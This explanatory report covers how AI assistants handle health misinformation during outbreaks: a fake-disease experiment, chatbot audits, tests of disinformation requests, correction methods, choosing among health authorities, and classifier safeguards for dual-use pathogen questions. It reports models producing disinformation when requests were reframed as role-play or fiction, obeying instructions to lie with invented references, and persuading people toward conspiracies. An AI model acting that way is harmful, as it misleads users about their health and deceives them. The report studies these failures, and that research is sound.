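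She made the papers easy to recognise as fakes. The lead author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and his name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". She wrote in the methods section that the whole paper was made up, including its 50 participants. She also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation as one source of funding.

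When Osmanovic Thunström then described red eyelids to assistants, they first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They brought up bixonimania, the invented condition, only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. The answers were less cautious when users asked about bixonimania by name. Microsoft's Copilot called it relatively rare, Gemini linked it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT helped people judge whether their symptoms fitted, according to ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), a Slovak broadcaster's summary of a report in *Nature*.

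The fake papers also fooled people. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more credible to the models. Tangermann notes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that both fake papers have since been taken down.

The experiment shows that assistants can repeat claims about an invented disease, but her account does not give the rate at which they named it or separate what models had learned in training from what they found by searching. The deception was also easier because no honest page about bixonimania existed to contradict the fakes. But there are hardly any pages about a real new disease at first either, so an assistant cannot treat scarce sources as proof that a disease is invented. It can tell the user that everything it found goes back to one group of authors,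 that nobody has reviewed their papers, and that no health authority has reported the disease.

Medical language seems to make false claims harder for models to catch. For a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, the study found that safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language. The ivermectin post, which mentioned RNA viruses and the cell nucleus, was written in this style.

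### False balance

An answer gives false balance when it presents a poorly supported claim as a serious rival to a well-supported one. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues looked for this, among other faults, in an audit published in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts on each subject rated the answers. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary user to ineffective treatment or to harm.

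CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that experts rated 49.6% of the 250 chatbot answers as problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly so. The chatbots did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition, and they refused to answer only twice.

Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced far fewer. In an outbreak, a user might ask "Does ivermectin treat hantavirus?", which has a short answer, or "What treatments are there for hantavirus?", which invites a list. Since no antiviral has been approved for hantavirus, a model that tries to give a list may include treatments that do not work.

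The figure of 49.6% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of today's assistants. Tiller and colleagues worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which may have overstated the problem, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They did not ask neutral versions of the same questions, so the size of the effect is unknown. The models are also old, and the version of ChatGPT dated from November 2022, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*.

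An assistant that tries to avoid false balance can make the opposite error of presenting an open question as settled. Tang's journal editorial *Misinformation about the recent hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship* (2026) corrects six myths and states flatly that Andes virus does not spread through the air. Scientific American's *The hantavirus outbreak is reviving some of the worst COVID conspiracies* (2026) says that airborne spread can't be ruled out, and WHO had still not settled the question in July. An assistant should give one side on ivermectin, but on the route of infection it should report that close contact explains most of what investigators saw and that they have not ruled out inhaled particles. Two of the links in Tang's editorial carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it supplies, so an assistant that cites the editorial may be relying partly on another assistant's search.

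### False material on request

Some users want an assistant to write false claims for them. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, tested how six assistants respond to such requests. Between 27 and 30 November 2025, they sent each assistant 90 requests in English through its public website, each in a new conversation. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that the drug hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. A third of the requests asked for the false material directly, a third asked the assistant to write as a character, and a third presented the task as fiction.

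Two reviewers read every answer. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer, and they never disagreed.

| Assistant | Direct requests (of 30) | As a character (of 30) | As fiction (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
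| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

On direct requests alone, Gemini would have ranked with ChatGPT and Claude, but indirect wording raised its rate of disinformation, as it did for Copilot and Meta AI. Grok produced less disinformation when playing a character than when asked directly. ChatGPT and Copilot differed strikingly even though they run on closely related OpenAI models. The filters and instructions each company adds may explain the gap, though the two model versions were not identical.

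Safeguards can weaken over time. In a 2023 test by some of the same researchers, Copilot rejected every direct request for disinformation, but by 2025 it complied with almost half. ChatGPT and Gemini had improved on direct requests, and Claude produced no disinformation in response to them in either year.

All six claims were old, and scientists had long rejected them. In the first days of an outbreak, an assistant may have no settled consensus to check a request against. If someone had asked on 10 May 2026 for a news story saying that poisoned water was killing people in Mongbwalu, nobody could yet have proved the story false, but the assistant could still have declined to present a guess as established fact. Modi and colleagues warn that performance may differ on emerging topics.

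Someone who builds a chatbot on a company's model can go further and give it standing instructions to deceive. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) describes a test in which researchers instructed five models to give false answers to health questions in a scientific style, with invented references to leading journals. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta did so every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half the time. During an outbreak, such a chatbot would look like a health service to its users, who would be unable to read its instructions.

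Refusing every request that involves a false claim would hinder people who work against misinformation. A health ministry may need examples of rumours to train its hotline staff, and a teacher may want pupils to analyse a misleading post. Modi and colleagues did not count an answer as disinformation if it included a clear disclaimer, so an assistant could fulfil such requests with a disclaimer and still pass their test.

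### How to correct a false claim

Psychologists once worried that repeating a false claim to correct it would strengthen belief in it, but later experiments rarely found this effect. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, therefore advises stating the fact, mentioning the false claim once, explaining why it is misleading, and restating the fact. It also warns against drawing attention to a claim that few people have heard. That risk is low when a user asks an assistant about a rumour, because the user already knows it. If the user asks only about the symptoms of Ebola, the assistant has no reason to mention a rumour about baking soda.

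The explanation should address the reason people find the claim convincing. To someone who has seen the ivermectin post, "there is no evidence" sounds like an evasion, because the post contained what looked like evidence. A better answer is that no treatment has been shown to cure hantavirus infection. In laboratory studies, ivermectin did block some viral proteins from entering the cell nucleus, but hantavirus does not need to enter the nucleus to multiply. The assistant should end by saying that early hospital care does help.

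Some people suspect that Moderna knew about the outbreak in advance because the company was working on a hantavirus vaccine. A post pointing this out had more than four million views. An assistant should confirm that the research is real, since denying it would look dishonest to anyone who checked, and explain why it was under way. Nilsson-Julien and Paternoster quote an expert at Johns Hopkins who said that scientists had known about the threat for decades.

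Small wording choices can also feed rumours. *Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*, a study of online searches, found that people searched for phrases such as "ebola new strain" and warns that this framing can encourage stories about engineered viruses. An assistant can avoid this problem by saying that the virus is rare but caused an outbreak in Uganda in 2007.

Many people who ask about false claims are worried rather than hostile. Monica Wang, who studies health misinformation at Boston University, told Scientific American that the aim is "not to dismiss concern but to calibrate concern appropriately based on evidence". When a parent asks whether hantavirus is the next COVID-19, the assistant can acknowledge that the parent remembers a real pandemic before explaining that Andes virus spreads far less easily. In the same article, the epidemiologist Katrine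 Wallace advises readers to distrust anyone who speaks with complete certainty. An assistant that corrects a rumour with complete certainty may sound to a careful reader like the people who spread it.

### Whether talking to an AI changes beliefs

The best-known experiment on this question is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them, then had each person hold a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory and answered the person's own evidence in the treatment group, and talked about something unrelated in the control group. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the treatment group, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed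 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

These results are evidence against the common view that facts cannot change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. But most participants still believed their theory to some extent. The model could also draw on years of published evidence about well-known theories, and it would have had much less evidence about a rumour that was two hours old.

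AI assistants can also strengthen false beliefs. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

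*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal and colleagues, 2025) reports more modest results from an experiment with 930 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which protects against several cancers. Parents who talked with a chatbot for three minutes scored 7 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale of intention to vaccinate than parents who received no message. Official health materials worked at least as well, and their effect lasted 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded by the follow-up at 15 days.

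Costello and colleagues measured belief in a theory that each person had chosen, while Sehgal and colleagues measured what parents intended to do about their children. Intentions are the more relevant measure in an outbreak, because a person can stop believing that Ebola is a hoax and still refuse to let health workers into the house. If a health authority has already published a clear leaflet in the user's language, an assistant may do as much good by sharing it as by arguing.

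## Which health authority to follow, and when its advice is in doubt

An assistant can most easily correct a rumour when all health authorities agree on the facts. Sometimes an authority is wrong, or two of them contradict each other, and the assistant has to decide how much to trust an official statement.

### The case for deference

Health authorities see data that no assistant can find, because laboratories and hospitals report cases to a ministry before anyone publishes them, and ministries pass serious events on to WHO. A warning about one district may be based on reports that won't appear online for days. An assistant that thinks the warning is exaggerated has usually seen less evidence than the people who issued it.

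Health authorities are also publicly accountable for their advice. A parliament can question a health minister, and journalists can ask why guidance has changed. But an assistant gives advice in private conversations, so two users may get different answers without either knowing.

A third argument, which would hold even if an assistant knew as much as the officials, is that some measures work only if nearly everyone follows them. The 42-day follow-up of contacts from the MV Hondius was one such measure. Most people who catch Andes virus fall ill sooner than that, so an assistant could truthfully have told a contact who felt well after four weeks that they were probably not infected. But if it had told hundreds of contacts this and they had all stopped watching for symptoms, a single late case could have started a new chain of infection.

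### The case against taking official statements as fact

Health authorities rely on each other's information, so one authority's error can spread to others. On 14 January 2020, WHO told the public that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of the new coronavirus passing between people. Some doctors in Wuhan already suspected that it did, and the police had reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the illness. China confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January. Between those dates, an assistant that cited both WHO and the Chinese authorities would have seemed to have two independent sources, although both relied on the same Chinese investigation.

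Officials can also make claims that the evidence contradicts. *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) lists false, misleading and baseless claims that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, made about COVID-19, vaccines, autism and other subjects. Official documents can be unreliable too. According to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*, a report from Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission cited papers that do not exist, and experts concluded that its writers had probably used generative AI. An assistant that ranked government documents above all other sources could repeat what another model made up as official findings.

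Kennedy himself argues against deference. In September 2026 he told a MAHA summit that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their medical advice. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026), Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, replies that AI aggregates the medical literature, so people who use it are getting medical expertise. If he is right, an assistant that departs from one official's advice is usually relying on other experts. But in the first weeks of a novel outbreak, those experts have published very little about the disease, so the assistant has the least to draw on when official advice is most likely to be wrong.

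### Three reversals during COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." Its scientific brief from the same days was more careful. WHO's experts thought that people mainly caught the virus through droplets and contact, but allowed for airborne spread during some hospital procedures. They noted that an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had not reported airborne transmission. This was weak evidence, because investigators who look for infections among close contacts will find most of them there. By then, American researchers had shown in a laboratory that the virus could survive in airborne particles for three hours, but not that people caught it that way.

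In July 2020, 239 scientists backed a public appeal to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19, and WHO acknowledged that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. WHO's public advice mentioned inhaled particles more clearly from spring 2021 but did not plainly use the word "airborne" until that December.

An assistant that had to follow WHO's post would have told people in March 2020 that the question of airborne spread was settled. A better answer, based on the brief and the laboratory study, would have been that WHO considered droplets and contact the main routes, that spread through the air remained possible, and that opening a window was an easy precaution either way. The assistant could have given this answer without overruling WHO, by noticing that WHO had claimed more in the post than in the brief. WHO was more cautious in 2026, when it left open for months the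 question of how Andes virus was spreading.

Early official advice on masks mixed a request with a factual claim. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect ordinary people from the virus, and that health workers who couldn't get them would be at risk. The US CDC changed its advice on 3 April and recommended cloth face coverings, citing evidence that people could spread the virus before they had symptoms. WHO waited until 5 June to advise governments to encourage masks in public where the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep their distance.

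In February an assistant could have passed on the request, since hospitals were short of masks, and said that nobody knew how much masks would protect the public. Trials of masks against influenza had given mixed results, and nobody had tested them against the new virus. The assistant would not have had to retract this answer in April. Later evidence did not justify complete confidence in masks either. In a trial among roughly 340,000 adults in rural Bangladesh, promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11%, while the effect of cloth masks could have been due to chance.

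Social media companies turned official advice into rules for removing posts. In April 2020 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that anything contradicting WHO's recommendations would break the company's rules. By then the CDC was recommending face coverings for the general public and WHO was not. If YouTube had applied the rule literally, it would have had to remove videos that repeated the US government's advice. The policy it published in May named local health authorities as well as WHO, which did not resolve cases where the two disagreed.

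Facebook's rule on the origin of the virus lasted less than four months. On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and others, the company began removing claims that the virus was man-made. The next day, a joint team of international and Chinese experts called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". But when their report came out on 30 March, WHO's Director-General said that all hypotheses remained open. In May, eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* calling for a fuller investigation. Facebook dropped the rule on 26 May, the day President Joe Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question.

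Many people confused the claim that the virus had been engineered with the claim that it had escaped from a laboratory. Geneticists had argued in March 2020 that nobody had engineered it, but their genetic evidence had less bearing on whether a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory studying it. In February 2021 an assistant could have separated the two claims, explained that the earlier SARS virus had come from animals, and added that investigators had seen too little early data from Wuhan to exclude an accident. That answer would still have been accurate in June 2025, when WHO's expert group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards animals but could not rule out a laboratory accident.

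Assistants still shouldn't simply trust their own reading of the evidence. In March 2020 a French team reported that hydroxychloroquine seemed to clear the virus, based on a few dozen patients. An assistant that relied on the published studies that week could easily have recommended the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it for emergency use on 28 March, the day of WHO's post about airborne spread, and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after a large trial had found no benefit. These reversals are also famous because the advice was wrong, while much other official advice from early 2020, such as staying at home when ill, has held up.

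### The dispute over whether Ebola was under control

On 11 September 2026 the Congolese government announced that the Ebola outbreak was "under control" and had peaked at the start of the third week of August. Three days earlier, WHO had called the outbreak "uncontrolled and increasingly heterogeneous", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo says Ebola outbreak "under control" despite persistent risks* (2026). The government had also just confirmed a first case in Sud-Ubangi, a province that borders none of the six already affected. On 17 September Africa CDC also described the outbreak as far from under control, according to AFP's *Ebola outbreak not yet under control, CDC warns* (2026).

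The authorities had very similar figures. On 3 September Wessam Mankoula, an Africa CDC official, counted nine health zones without a new case for at least 21 days and 51 where the virus was still spreading, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC says too early to declare DR Congo Ebola outbreak under control* (2026). Eight days later the government counted ten zones without a new case for that long. Mankoula agreed that cases had almost levelled off, but pointed out that they had also levelled off in June before rising again. The dispute was largely about what "under control" means. The government emphasised the decline since August, whereas Africa CDC wanted to see it last.

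An assistant could have split the government's announcement into two claims, one about the peak and one about control. The counts that WHO and the government published allow a rough check of both.

| Period in 2026 | New confirmed cases in the DRC | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 26 August | 2,189 | 81 |
| 26 August to 10 September | 1,228 | 82 |
| 10 September to 20 October | 2,682 | 67 |
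| 20 October to 2 December | 2,846 | 66 |

The claim about the peak may well have been correct, since the daily average fell by nearly a fifth after 10 September. These figures can't establish the exact week, because laboratories confirm cases some time after people fall ill. Jean-Jacques Mbungani Mbanda, a former Congolese health minister, also pointed out at the time that different areas can peak at different times and that the curve leaves out undetected infections.

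Later events have undermined the claim about control. The DRC confirmed another 5,528 cases between 10 September and 2 December, and the daily average stopped falling. By 20 October the virus had reached an eighth province, and WHO reported that 307 of the 482 most recent deaths had happened outside treatment centres. On 15 November Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, said the outbreak was still not under control, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo Ebola Outbreak Still Out of Control Six Months On* (2026).

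An assistant could have quoted WHO selectively to support either side. In a report published on 28 August, WHO's Emergency Committee expressed "grave concern" about the epidemic's rapid growth. On 16 September, WHO said it was gaining ground against the virus. Five days later, IFLScience's *Record-Breaking Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak "Still Serious" And Not Fully Controlled* (2026) listed WHO among the bodies that had rejected the minister's claim. These statements are compatible, because a response can make progress in some places while an outbreak remains out of control overall, but a one-line summary would leave this out.

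All the authorities also had an interest in how the outbreak was described. A government that has contained an outbreak can expect trade and visitors to return, while WHO and Africa CDC needed donors to stay concerned enough to pay for the response. These interests are a good reason for an assistant to report the figures along with each authority's description of them, though they are not evidence that any authority distorted the facts.

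Some differences between authorities hardly matter. In mid-November the Congolese government reported 5,500 deaths and Africa CDC reported 5,400, according to Inquisitr's *Africa CDC says Congo Ebola outbreak remains uncontrolled at 6 months* (2026). Rounding or different reporting dates could explain the gap. An assistant can answer "about 5,400 to 5,500" without suggesting a dispute.

### American vaccine advice

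For many years an assistant could safely send an American parent to the CDC for advice about vaccines. In November 2025 the agency rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had said that studies show no link. The new text said the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not based on evidence. *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), from the liberal news site National Memo, reports that the agency's own scientists were stunned. The public-health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist attributes the change to a health department directive and calls the new claims scientifically false. At first the old heading, that vaccines do not cause autism, stayed on the page with an asterisk, so an assistant that retrieved the page could have quoted either statement as the CDC's view.

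In August 2026 President Trump, who had publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, issued an order on them. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's closed-door research had still not produced evidence of a link. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that by then many paediatricians felt they could no longer direct families to the CDC, and some were writing their own guidance. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii had formed an alliance in 2025 to issue joint vaccine recommendations. "Follow the local authority" is therefore ambiguous for a parent in Portland, whose state and federal governments may give different advice.

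The United States also left WHO in January 2026. This doesn't affect whether WHO's statements are true. An American who asks how many people have Ebola still needs WHO's published counts, because they come from laboratories in the DRC.

One bad page doesn't discredit everything the CDC publishes. Political pressure over childhood vaccines is a poor reason to doubt the agency's instructions for isolating an Ebola patient. But Your Local Epidemiologist reports that the CDC has fired experts and that many others have left, which could weaken its advice on any subject.

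In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a layperson choosing between experts who disagree could compare their arguments, see whether other experts agree, and look at their credentials, interests and past record. An assistant can check most of these. For vaccines and autism, nearly all of them count against a link. Decades of studies have found none, paediatricians and scientists in other countries agree, and the CDC changed its text after a directive, not because of new research. Goldman also warned that agreement counts for less when experts are not independent. WHO and Africa CDC agreed about the DRC in September, but both relied on the government's case counts for their assessments.

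### Chatbots run by authorities

Users might expect a health authority's own chatbot to give its current official advice. WHO's S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health) is an early example of how such a chatbot can fail to do so. WHO launched it on 2 April 2024 as a talking avatar that explained subjects such as healthy eating, tobacco and mental health in eight languages. An earlier WHO avatar, Florence, had answered questions about COVID-19.

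*WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) describes several wrong or missing answers from the chatbot, S.A.R.A.H. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. It told a user that the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was still in trials, more than a year after American regulators had approved it. When a user asked whether deaths from hepatitis were increasing, it could not give details from a recent WHO report until the user told it to check WHO's website.

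WHO had warned that the answers might be inaccurate. It had also programmed S.A.R.A.H. to avoid discussing specific drugs and other topics outside WHO's remit, so the chatbot often referred people to a WHO page or a health professional. These examples come from a few questions that journalists and researchers put to a model that is now very old. But the problem with the hepatitis figures could recur in an outbreak even with a newer model, because an authority's chatbot would still need a reliable way to find the authority's latest numbers.

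The White House launched a much more ambitious service, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects for CBS News and found that it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. This is a weakness of the design, because a chatbot that can consult only official pages has no other source to correct a bad one. Gounder published the results the day after the launch, so they don't show how the service performs now.

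America.gov relied on official sources but sometimes disagreed with the officials in charge, because a government keeps many records and some of them will contradict its politicians. In August, Trump had claimed that the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. According to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, America.gov answered that the country did not require 72 shots, that the CDC gives clinicians guidance, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

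Such answers can disappear quickly. On the morning of its launch, America.gov contradicted Trump's claim that grocery prices had fallen sharply. By the afternoon it refused to answer the question, but by the evening it was answering similar questions again. It also stated that official reviews had not found enough fraud to change the result of the 2020 election, then declined to answer the same question a day later. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. None of these questions concerned an outbreak, but a government that runs a chatbot could withhold case counts in the same way, and users would not know whether a policy or a fault had caused the refusal.

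### Rules that bind and claims that don't

When a government orders someone into quarantine, they have to comply even if the scientific case for the order is weak. Neither WHO nor a consensus among scientists can override the order. Suppose a country requires everyone arriving from Uganda to isolate for 21 days, and a traveller who met nobody sick asks whether this is necessary. The assistant should explain that the order is legally binding, what it requires and how to challenge it. It can add that the traveller's risk of having Ebola is very low, but it should not present this as permission to go out.

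Travel rules show why an assistant needs to distinguish law from evidence. Governments do not have to follow WHO's advice against travel restrictions. In 2014, Australia and Canada suspended visas for people from the countries worst affected by the West African Ebola epidemic. The International Health Regulations permit extra measures under certain conditions. A state that refuses entry to travellers must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its public-health reasons.

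Someone who asks whether they can fly from Kampala to another country needs that country's entry rules, whatever WHO recommends. If they ask whether a travel ban would work, they need the arguments on both sides. WHO and many epidemiologists argue that bans drive travellers onto routes where nobody checks them, hinder the movement of health workers and supplies, and punish countries for reporting outbreaks. Supporters reply that delaying an outbreak's arrival by even a few weeks gives a country time to prepare. Australia and New Zealand kept COVID-19 deaths very low in 2020 and 2021 with strict border controls, though both are islands and Ebola spreads differently from COVID-19.

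Some governments misuse health law, which is the best objection to deferring to local authorities on legal matters. The police who reprimanded Li Wenliang were a local authority. If someone in a country that punishes "rumours" asks about unreported cases, the assistant should warn them about the law, because breaking it could put them in prison, but it does not have to repeat the government's claim that there are no such cases.

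### Four policies applied to one question

Suppose a trader in Kinshasa who was planning a trip to Bunia, in Ituri, had asked an AI assistant on 12 September 2026 whether the Ebola outbreak was under control. The answer would have depended on which health authority the assistant followed and when it doubted that authority's advice.

| Policy | Answer to the trader | Who has held a similar position | Best objection |
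|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's local authority | Yes, and it peaked in August. | The White House, in limiting America.gov to US government sources | A ministry that announces success is judging its own work. |
| Follow WHO | No, it remains uncontrolled. | YouTube's chief executive in April 2020 | WHO can be wrong, as it was about airborne spread. |
| Follow the weight of the evidence | Probably not. Cases have levelled off, but the virus is still spreading in most affected zones. | Kennedy, and the paediatricians who reject his vaccine advice | The assistant sees only published data and may misread it. |
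| Report each view with its source and reasons | The government says yes and WHO says no, for these reasons. | News agencies, and Wikipedia in its rules on disputed subjects | The trader still has to decide who is right. |

An assistant that follows the local authority works out where the user is, finds the responsible ministry and repeats its latest statement. This approach respects the body with legal power and local knowledge, and it usually gives the user the right phone numbers and testing sites. In this case, the assistant would have reassured the trader about a trip to the province where the outbreak began. The government had also called for continued vigilance, but the assistant could easily have left that out of a short summary.

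If assistants follow WHO, they don't have to rely on a government's assessment of its own response, and users in every country get the same answer. But WHO's independence is limited, because it relies on governments for most of its data and needs their permission to work on their territory. This gives it reasons to avoid public quarrels with them. In this case it did contradict the government, and later counts supported WHO.

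An assistant that follows the weight of the evidence has to do more work. It would have found that the DRC had confirmed 7,022 cases by 10 September, that daily new cases were no lower than in August, and that the virus had just reached a distant province. It could then have given the trader a useful answer that didn't depend on anyone's choice of words. People who reach opposite conclusions defend this policy. Kennedy wants Americans to use AI to question experts, while paediatricians use published research to question Kennedy. Emanuel objects that Kennedy "wants AI to mimic what he says", which good AI will not do. A more general worry is that early evidence can be misleading. An assistant that relied on it would have recommended hydroxychloroquine, which proved useless against Covid-19.

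Reporting each view lets the user see the disagreement and check the sources. Xinhua's article about the government's announcement, for example, included WHO's assessment and Mbungani's doubts. This approach suits the DRC dispute, in which both sides had real evidence. But an assistant would serve an American parent badly by giving the CDC's rewritten page the same weight as decades of studies on vaccines and autism. Wikipedia deals with this problem by requiring its editors to cover views in proportion to their support in reliable sources, so they still have to weigh the evidence.

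No single authority was the right one to follow every time. An assistant that always followed WHO would have given good answers about controlling the outbreak in the DRC and about vaccines and autism, but a bad one about airborne spread in March 2020. One that always followed the US government would have recommended masks earlier, but given worse advice on vaccines five years later.

An assistant would have answered the trader best by combining two of these policies. It would have started with "no, not yet", then explained that the government pointed to falling numbers since August, while WHO and Africa CDC pointed to the many places where the virus was still spreading. Finally, it would have advised the trader to avoid sick people and funerals in Bunia and to obey any health checks on the way.

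This works because the assistant could cite published evidence and the trader could check it. When less evidence has been published, an assistant has weaker grounds for disagreeing with an authority. If the same trader had asked on 16 May whether a sick neighbour in Kinshasa had tested positive for Ebola, only the laboratory and the health ministry could have known. The assistant should have sent the trader to the ministry's hotline and accepted the ministry's answer unless other evidence emerged.

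## Requests to characterize a new pathogen

Characterising a pathogen means finding out what it is, how it spreads and what stops it. Until scientists have done this, a health ministry cannot tell people what is making them ill. Scientists also put these questions to AI assistants, and developers restrict some of the answers because they could help a person make a disease worse.

### Why some questions about a pathogen are dual-use

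Responders need facts about a new pathogen to make practical decisions. Once a virus is identified, a laboratory knows which test will detect it and a doctor knows which treatments might work. The route of spread determines who has to isolate and what nurses should wear. A hospital needs to know what destroys the virus on surfaces, and vaccine developers need to know what kind of immune response protects people.

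A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve protective research or cause serious harm. "How does Andes virus spread?" hardly counts, because health authorities publish the answer. Requests are harder to judge when someone asks why a virus behaves as it does and what would change that. A laboratory watching for a more dangerous variant needs to know what to look for, but the same knowledge could help someone create one. Even making a vaccine can involve dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they are trying to protect people against.

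### Who asks, and what the published rules allow

A developer that does not know who its users are can sort their requests only by subject and wording, so a virologist and an impostor who type the same question get the same treatment. Anthropic has described in some detail its rules for Claude Fable 5, the powerful public model it launched in June 2026. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI calls its approach to dual-use biology conservative and concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

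The table applies the two companies' published rules to six kinds of user. The questions are examples, and a real filter might treat some of them differently.

| Who asks | Typical question | What the published rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| A curious member of the public | Can I catch this on a bus? | Fable 5 should answer everyday health questions. |
| A journalist | How did the laboratory identify the virus? | Fable 5 should answer at an educational level, but may pass detailed virology to a weaker model. |
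| A clinician | What does this test result mean for my patient? | Fable 5 should help with clinical tasks, more readily since August 2026. |
| A public health laboratory | Will our test detect this virus? | Fable 5 may pass the question on as virology. OpenAI's approved uses for vetted organisations include diagnostics and public health. |
| A vaccine researcher | Which part of the virus should a vaccine target? | Fable 5 passes on most such work. Both companies offer vetted researchers fuller access. |
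| A user who wants to cause harm | How could someone make this virus worse? | Safety classifiers should block the request, and the company may ban the account and inform the authorities. |

The public health laboratory is in the most awkward position because its question is urgent and clearly serves the public, but falls within virology, which Fable 5 still treats as dual-use.

A user can also trigger a block without asking anything sensitive, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A journalist's simple question about Bundibugyo virus could go to a weaker model because a search returned a technical paper.

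### From model training to account review

Developers train their models to be careful with dual-use biology, and add other protections in case a model misjudges a request. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists safer model behaviour alongside monitoring, enforcement and testing by outside experts. OpenAI first applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, in July 2025.

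Safety classifiers used to cover much less biology than they do now. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed them narrowly at certain tasks in weapons development. A year later, it doubted that this was enough. It said that well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and that models had become much better at real scientific work, so it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that covered most requests about biology and chemistry.

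In August, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. In September it made a weaker claim, that it could no longer rule out such help from today's models based on the evidence. Both claims rest largely on the company's own tests. When Anthropic assessed a later model, Mythos 5.1, critics objected that it had disclosed no independent check of the biological risk.

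To build a classifier, Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted subjects from restricted ones, creates training examples from the rules, and trains the classifier on them. Anthropic deliberately includes a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless but resemble restricted ones. With a wider margin, the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more requests from students and doctors.

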